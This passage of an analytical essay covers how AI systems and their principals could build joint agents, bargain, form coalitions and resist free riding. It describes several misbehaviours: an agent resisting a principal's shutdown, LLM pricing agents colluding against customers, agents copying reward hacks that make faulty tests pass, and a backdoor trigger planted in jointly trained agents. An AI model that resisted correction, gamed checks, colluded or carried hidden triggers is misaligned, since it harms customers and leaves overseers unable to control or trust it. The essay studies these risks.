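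That may answer the objection for AI systems that can adopt such a procedure, but it does little to answer it for human principals, who learn things and change their minds, and whose governments lose elections. Unaligned systems might therefore be able to make bets with each other that people could not be trusted to honor.

### Building the agent in the open

Even after the principals agree on a goal, each has to be sure that the agent will pursue it. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AI systems to two companies that could gain by cooperating. Companies that merge avoid some of the costs of trading, but then have to monitor managers and employees with their own interests. Two AI systems that built a third to act for them would need to check it only once, during construction, which Dai thought would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI system is running.

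The procedure, as Dai later described it, goes roughly like this:

1. A and B exchange proposals until they agree on how the new agent will make decisions.
2. They build it together, and each watches the construction to make sure that the agent matches the agreement.
3. Each transfers its resources to the new agent.

In Dai's version, the two original systems then shut down. With a compromise agent, the principals would transfer only what its mandate requires, and their own AI systems would keep running.

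The side that transfers its resources first seems to take a risk. Dai's solution is to program the new agent so that if only A has transferred its resources, the agent uses them exactly as A would have, and likewise for B. The agent starts on the compromise once both have transferred, so neither loses anything by going first. Human principals would probably find it simpler to have the agent return the resources if the other side doesn't transfer its own within a week.

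Readers of the proposal turned it into a game for two players. Each submits a joint plan and a fallback move. If the plans match, the new agent carries out the plan. Otherwise, each player makes its fallback move. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit "both cooperate" with defection as the fallback. Each then gets 2, and a player that submits anything else gets at most 1. The readers found that this game can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, as can games between programs that read each other's code. So joint construction is another way to enforce agreements, but it has the same problem of too many equilibria. Dai wanted joint construction to replace courts and left bargaining as a separate problem.

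Unaligned AI systems with explicit goals could use the same procedure, perhaps more easily than people can. Dai thought any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one agent this way. A coalition that expected several small rivals could then face a unified one.

### Goals that people can't state

The weighted sum needs a utility function from each principal, and people don't have one written down. Critch suggests that the agent could learn it by watching and asking them, but they might not answer honestly. Someone who wants six units of something could claim to want twelve, then trade away the six they never wanted for a concession elsewhere.

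If asked which of two options they prefer, people would often honestly answer that they don't know. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options. It represents each person by a set of utility functions and the group by a set of weighted sums of those functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a condition that prevents the group from ignoring any combination of its members' possible utility functions. For each way of picking one function per person, the group's set must include some weighted sum of those functions.

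Suppose A hasn't decided how much a forest matters compared with money, and two utility functions both seem reasonable to A. If B is undecided in the same way, the joint agent has to respect four combinations, and with ten such principals it has to respect 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agent can rank one plan above another only if it does better under the weighted sum of utilities for every combination, so the more undecided its principals are, the fewer choices it can make for them. When it can't rank the plans, it needs a default, such as leaving things as they are, or it has to go back and ask. That would be a sensible way to treat people who want flexible influence, but it brings back many of the delays that an explicit goal was supposed to remove.

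### One goal crowding out the other

Equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment. In Dai's other example, one AI system wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. Each counts success as 1 and anything else as 0. If they build an agent that maximizes the sum of their scores, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so if staples have a 51% chance and paperclips 49%, it will make only staples. The paperclip system can predict this, so it won't agree to the merger.

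The two systems would do better to toss a coin and then build an agent that serves the winner. If the agent is an ordinary utility maximizer, it has no reason to toss the coin, because the gamble can't be worth more to it than the better of the two outcomes. The principals therefore have to toss the coin before the agent takes over or write the toss into its mandate as a rule.

Something similar can happen with more ordinary goals. Suppose a joint agent has 100 units of money to spend, and each unit buys either 3 points of utility for A or 2 for B. With equal weights, it spends everything on A. Adjusting the weights doesn't help much, because B gets nothing when B's weight is below 1.5 times A's and everything when it is above that. At exactly 1.5 times, every split scores the same. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that small changes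 in the weights no longer cause such jumps.

A simpler remedy is to guarantee each principal a budget. If the agent spends 50 units on each, A gets 150 points and B gets 100. This is as efficient as spending everything on A, since B can't get more without A getting less. Budgets are wasteful when principals could gain by trading parts of them, for instance because A's project needs most of its money this year and B's needs it next year. The mandate should therefore let the agent arrange such trades.

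### Flaws hidden during construction

Dai's inspection works best on an agent whose builders write out its goal in a form they can read. Developers train today's most capable systems instead of writing out their goals. A and B could agree on the training data and code and watch the whole training run. They would then know how the agent was made, but not necessarily what it will do.

Either side could use this to plant a backdoor. A could slip examples into the data that teach the agent to favor A whenever a certain phrase appears, and B would be unlikely to come across that phrase by testing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation could let one side place backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure and could also leak sensitive information. A may therefore be unable to show B some of what B would need to inspect.

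The side with better engineers can hide things in the agent that the other side can't find. The weaker side could ask for a simpler design, bring in outside auditors, or insist on data that a third party chose. A treaty executor made of ordinary code is safest here because it is the easiest to check. Broad mandates would bring a coalition closest to the efficiency of a unified rival, but they seem to need the kind of agent that is hardest to inspect.

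### Committing too early, or too late

A mandate can also match what its principals wanted when they signed it but not what they want later. Someone who locked in their views at 20 would often regret it at 50, and a joint agent might act on its mandate for much longer than that. The mandate also becomes harder to undo the more the agent controls.

Waiting to make an agreement also has risks. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* contrasts a future in which powers make early, binding agreements to share power with one in which they don't. In the second, one power eventually pulls ahead, and by then it is too late for the others to negotiate, so they end up with nothing.

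Suppose two countries each think they have an even chance of ending up with all of 100 units, and each values a share at the square root of its size. All 100 units are then worth 10, and 50 units are worth about 7.1. Leaving the outcome to chance is worth 5 to each country, so both would gain by agreeing now to an equal split. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has no selfish reason to agree to that split. The deal also fails if both are so overconfident that each thinks it has more than a 71% chance of winning, because each would then prefer to gamble.

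The two concerns are about different parts of an agreement, which suggests settling those parts separately. The countries could bind themselves early to how much each will control and leave open what each will do with its share. A joint agent would protect the shares and perhaps prevent a few irreversible actions, such as one side destroying the other's share. The countries would give up some of the gains from a shared goal, at least for a while.

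Expiry dates are another safeguard, but the parties have to decide what happens if they don't renew. If each gets back what it put in plus an equal share of the growth, neither can easily extract concessions by threatening not to renew. If the main asset is a single AI model that they can't divide, whoever could manage better without it will have more bargaining power.

### Who may correct the agent

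One principal will eventually want to change the joint agent. Suppose A asks to shut it down, which would benefit A by 6 and harm B by 10. An agent that weighs their interests equally will keep running, and it may resist A's attempts to stop it. It would be working as designed, because B's interests are part of its goal. The mandate would have to explicitly grant any right to stop the agent, as a rule that overrides the total of benefits and harms.

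It helps to separate repairs from changes of mind. A repair is needed when the agent departs from its written mandate, for example by paying the wrong account. An auditor that both principals trust could confirm the fault and order the fix, so that neither could disguise a power grab as a repair. Confirming a fault is easy when the mandate is a treaty with exact terms, but harder when the mandate is to maximize a weighted sum of things that the principals never fully stated, because the auditor has much less to compare the agent's behavior with.

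B shouldn't be able to veto a change in A's goals, or A could be stuck with its old ones. But A also shouldn't gain influence by claiming that everything now matters more to it. The agent could give each principal a fixed number of points a year to spread over whatever it cares about. A could then move points from industry to forests without gaining any. This doesn't work for changes that reach beyond A's own share, such as a new belief that the joint project is wrong. A may then want to take its resources and leave, and the mandate has to specify whether it can.

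## Coalitions of many: free riding, breakaway groups and collusion

A deal between two principals ends when one leaves, but a larger coalition can continue, and the principal who left may still benefit from what it does. Protection against a unified rival also covers outsiders, so each principal would like the coalition to exist without contributing to it. This problem arises even when everyone has full information, unlike the one Mailath and Postlewaite identified, in which private information can block projects that need everyone's consent.

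### Paying for a shared defense

Suppose ten principals can each contribute to a joint defense. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the contributor and gives each of the ten principals 0.3 units, for a total of 3. The contributor gets back only 0.3 units, so without an agreement nobody contributes. If all ten contributed, each would gain 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 units, and the total of 20 would be the joint optimum.

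They could sign a contract that obliges every signatory to contribute and takes effect once four have signed.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |

A fifth principal would get 0.5 by signing but gets 1.2 by staying out, so it stays out. If one of the four pulled out, the contract would lapse and that principal would get 0 instead of 0.2, so all four stay. The contract stays at four members and achieves 8 of the possible 20.

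Even that assumes the ten can agree on which four will sign, although each would rather be an outsider. If they can't agree, each may decide at random whether to sign. In the equilibrium where each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 14%, and the contract takes effect only about 4% of the time.

The contract could instead require all ten signatures. A principal who refused would then get 0 instead of 2. But every principal would also have a veto, and the last to sign could demand part of the 18 that the other nine stand to gain.

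The requirement that all ten sign is also hard to believe. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine are better off signing a new contract without it, which gives them 1.7 each. The tenth gets 2.7, so it will refuse if it expects them to do this. A ninth principal can reason the same way about the other eight, and so on until only four are left. A program that returns everyone's deposit unless all ten sign doesn't solve this, because the nine can start another program the next day.

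The threat is more believable in the three-player public goods game from *CoopEval*. If two players contribute and the third doesn't, the two contributors get 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed, so they lose nothing by calling the project off.

### When taking part is voluntary

Coase's argument that free bargaining leads to efficient outcomes assumes that the parties have already agreed to bargain. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a truly voluntary agreement, each party first decides alone whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain with one another. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

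Even a small cost of joining the negotiations can stop the ten principals from cooperating. Suppose that joining costs each of them 0.25, and that those who join contribute whenever this benefits them as a group. If exactly three others join, a fourth principal makes the project worthwhile and gains 0.2, which is less than the cost of joining. If more than three others join, they will go ahead without this principal, so it does better by staying out. So nobody joins, and a total cost of 2.5 prevents a gain of 20. AI negotiators could make joining almost free, but that alone would only get the ten back to a contract with four members.

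In Paltseva and Ellingsen's model of contract negotiations (*Confining the Coase Theorem*), two players reach efficient outcomes whether or not they can refuse to negotiate. With more than two players and voluntary participation, some situations have only inefficient equilibria of the kind they study. Jackson and Wilkie have a more hopeful result, that unilateral promises can support efficiency among three or more players, but Paltseva and Ellingsen's assumptions seem more realistic for a coalition that can't compel anyone to negotiate.

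A milder threat might be easier to believe. If the tenth principal refuses, the nine could cut their contributions to 70% instead of canceling them. The tenth would then get 1.89 as an outsider, less than the 2 it gets by joining. Each of the nine would lose 0.51 by carrying out this threat, compared with 1.7 by canceling. They would still be tempted to back down, but much less.

The coalition could also offer members something it can deny to outsiders, such as access to its data centers or its contract enforcer. Joining a group that will go ahead anyway leaves a principal 0.7 worse off than staying out. If membership brings extra benefits worth more than that, every principal does better by joining, no matter how many others have joined.

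Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. A government can coerce its own firms and people by taxing them to pay for the defense. Nobody has that power over governments, so they would have to rely on benefits they can withhold or on sanctions against outsiders. Sanctions are costly to impose and create their own free-riding problem.

### Groups that break away

A coalition can also lose several members at once. A way of dividing the gains is in the *core* if no group of members could all do better by leaving and making their own arrangement.

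Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that whatever the division, some group could do better by breaking away. Suppose A, B and C have 100 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer C 50, and so on. No division is stable, because a stable one would have to give every pair at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts each party twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, which is more than the 100 available. Letting A, B and C read each other's code doesn't help, since there is still no stable division.

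The parties can avoid the cycle by changing the rules. If a division needs all three votes, any division is stable, but each party has a veto. If only A has a veto and needs one other vote, the only stable division gives A everything, because B and C can always undercut each other.

Deposits allow a more equal result. Under an equal split, any two parties hold about 67 between them and could gain 33 by taking the rest. If each loses a deposit of 17 by voting to reopen the split, they would lose more than they gain. This only works if the two can't vote to return their own deposits, which could be hard to prevent if a majority also controls the enforcer.

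A division in the core isn't necessarily fair. Suppose three members own data centers and four own AI models, and each data center earns 10 when paired with a model. The core gives all 30 to the owners of the data centers, because one model is always left over and its owner would accept even a tiny share to replace one of the others.

For a shared defense, the core depends on how a group expects the others to respond if it leaves. If everyone else stops contributing, even a breakaway group of nine gets only 1.7 each, less than the 2 each they get in the full coalition. But if everyone else keeps contributing, a single principal gains by leaving.

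### Mediators that hold groups together

In a *strong equilibrium*, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann, no group of players can benefit all its members by changing their choices together. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Many games have no strong equilibrium.

A mediator can sometimes create a *strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009), in which the players delegate their moves to the mediator and no group could make all its members better off by doing something else.

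The ten principals could use a mediator that contributes for everyone if all ten delegate, and for nobody otherwise. A lone principal that stays out gets 0 instead of 2. A group that stays out and contributes on its own gets at most 1.7 each. The ten can't all get more than 2, because 20 is the largest possible total. Delegation by everyone is therefore a strong equilibrium. It is also better protected against free riding than the contract that needs ten signatures, as long as everyone decides at the same time and the mediator acts at once. If the other nine learn of a refusal before the mediator acts, they can withdraw and contribute without the tenth, who can then free ride again.

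*Group Dominant Strategies* describes an earlier result by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, who also wrote this paper, for games in which all players have the same options and those who choose the same option get the same payoff. In these games, a mediator that can see everyone's moves can turn a fair outcome (roughly the one that is best for the worst-off player) into a strong equilibrium. The paper also studies a stricter standard, under which delegating to the mediator must remain the best choice for every group even if players outside the group do something unexpected. Mediators generally can't meet this standard in many kinds of games, including those where one side's gain is the other's loss.

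Mediators can't make an agreement stable when three parties divide 100 by majority vote, either. Whatever the mediator does for those who delegate, two parties can stay out and take all 100. A weaker standard would count only breakaway groups that are themselves stable. A and B may hesitate to cut out C if each expects the other to partner with C next, but that depends on their foresight rather than on a rule.

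### Agents that cooperate against customers

These tools would also help groups that everyone else would rather see break up. Companies could use them to keep prices high, and AI negotiators could go easy on each other at their principals' expense.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly set prices for competing sellers. Agents told to maximize long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price when there were two of them, 36% more when there were three, 11% more with four and 3% more with five. Differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. The markup fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's prices. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the markup at 21%, because the larger model led and the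 smaller one followed.

High prices don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price, and comparing how its competitor behaved in the copy and the original. Of nine models tested in a pricing game without further training, only one punished price cuts. Others kept prices high by following fixed rules that ignored the competitor, and most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. A small model trained against a competitor that kept undercutting it did learn to match price cuts. Two copies of the trained model could then enforce high prices against each other, but only in four of nine training runs and only against large cuts.

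Keppo and colleagues argue that the price is what matters for policy, since customers pay it regardless of the agents' reasoning. They are right about the harm, but a cartel without enforcement is fragile, because a seller that discovers it can safely undercut the others has a strong incentive to do so. Contracts and readable programs could let sellers punish undercutting, so experiments without them may understate how well AI agents could collude. An explicit price-fixing contract would at least leave evidence, but Tran and Yu note that competition law may not cover agents that settle on high prices without any agreement.

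Customers' own agents may not protect them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The strategies reinforced each other and harmed consumers, even without any agreement between the platforms and sellers. *Colosseum* (2026) looks for collusion among agents that are all supposed to serve one joint objective. A coalition would have to watch for such collusion in any project it gives to a team of agents.

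### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other without colluding. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned that wrong answer.

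When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching cheats helped, but it did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When the record listed an acceptance as reversed by an audit, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission. But the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats.

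Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each saw its six neighbors' code without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already marked it as accepted.

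The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. But most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

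These were programming tasks, and the agents had no principals with conflicting interests. Still, the results suggest a danger in the public records that coalitions use to punish members who break promises. If a record shows that someone broke a rule and got away with it, other members' agents may do the same. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before that. A coalition could similarly wait for an auditor to check a promise before marking it as kept. A unified rival might need the same precautions, since the agents in most of these experiments were copies of one model.

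### Keeping the tools from plotters

The most serious danger is that a small group uses coordination tools to seize power. Plotters have trouble trusting each other, and any of them might inform the authorities. Suppose a coup needs 20 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of informing. The plot stays secret only about 36% of the time. If AI systems do most of the work and the coup needs only three people, that rises to about 86%. Private ways to find allies, verify their intentions and bind them to a plan would help the plotters further.

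Some advocates of coordination technology respond that developers should concentrate on tools that help defenders more than attackers. They argue that the benefits are very large, and that the world may need better coordination to handle powerful AI safely, including coordination against coups. They also expect someone to build these tools anyway, so people who start early and take the risks seriously can influence which versions get built and who gets them. They consider some uses fairly safe, such as helping large groups find common ground in public or showing everyone how proposed rules could be abused. They worry more about confidential tools, and they leave open whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

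One objection is that developers can choose what to build but not how people use it. Free riding strengthens this objection. Three firms in a cartel each get a large share of its profits, so their main obstacle is holding each other to the deal. Their thousands of customers face that obstacle too, and each has little reason to help resist the cartel, since the benefit to any one customer would be tiny. A new way to enforce agreements could therefore help the cartel more than its victims, even if everyone has access to it. Access may also be unequal, because companies usually adopt new technology faster than governments do.

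Publicity favors defenders, because a defense pact can work in the open and a coup or price-fixing deal usually can't. A coalition's enforcer could therefore refuse to carry out any contract it hasn't published, and regulators could require the same of commercial services. A publication rule wouldn't stop plotters who run attested programs on their own machines, and it would rule out some useful agreements, such as an arms treaty whose inspectors have to keep military secrets.

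The advocates are probably right that declining to build these tools wouldn't keep them from plotters for long. That supports building the open ones early, but it is a much weaker argument for building the confidential ones early, because that could give plotters something they couldn't have built themselves. For the confidential tools, developers could start with uses in which an outside body, such as a court supervising an audit, can inspect the agreement without publishing it. Someone would still have to make sure that the plotters don't control the court.
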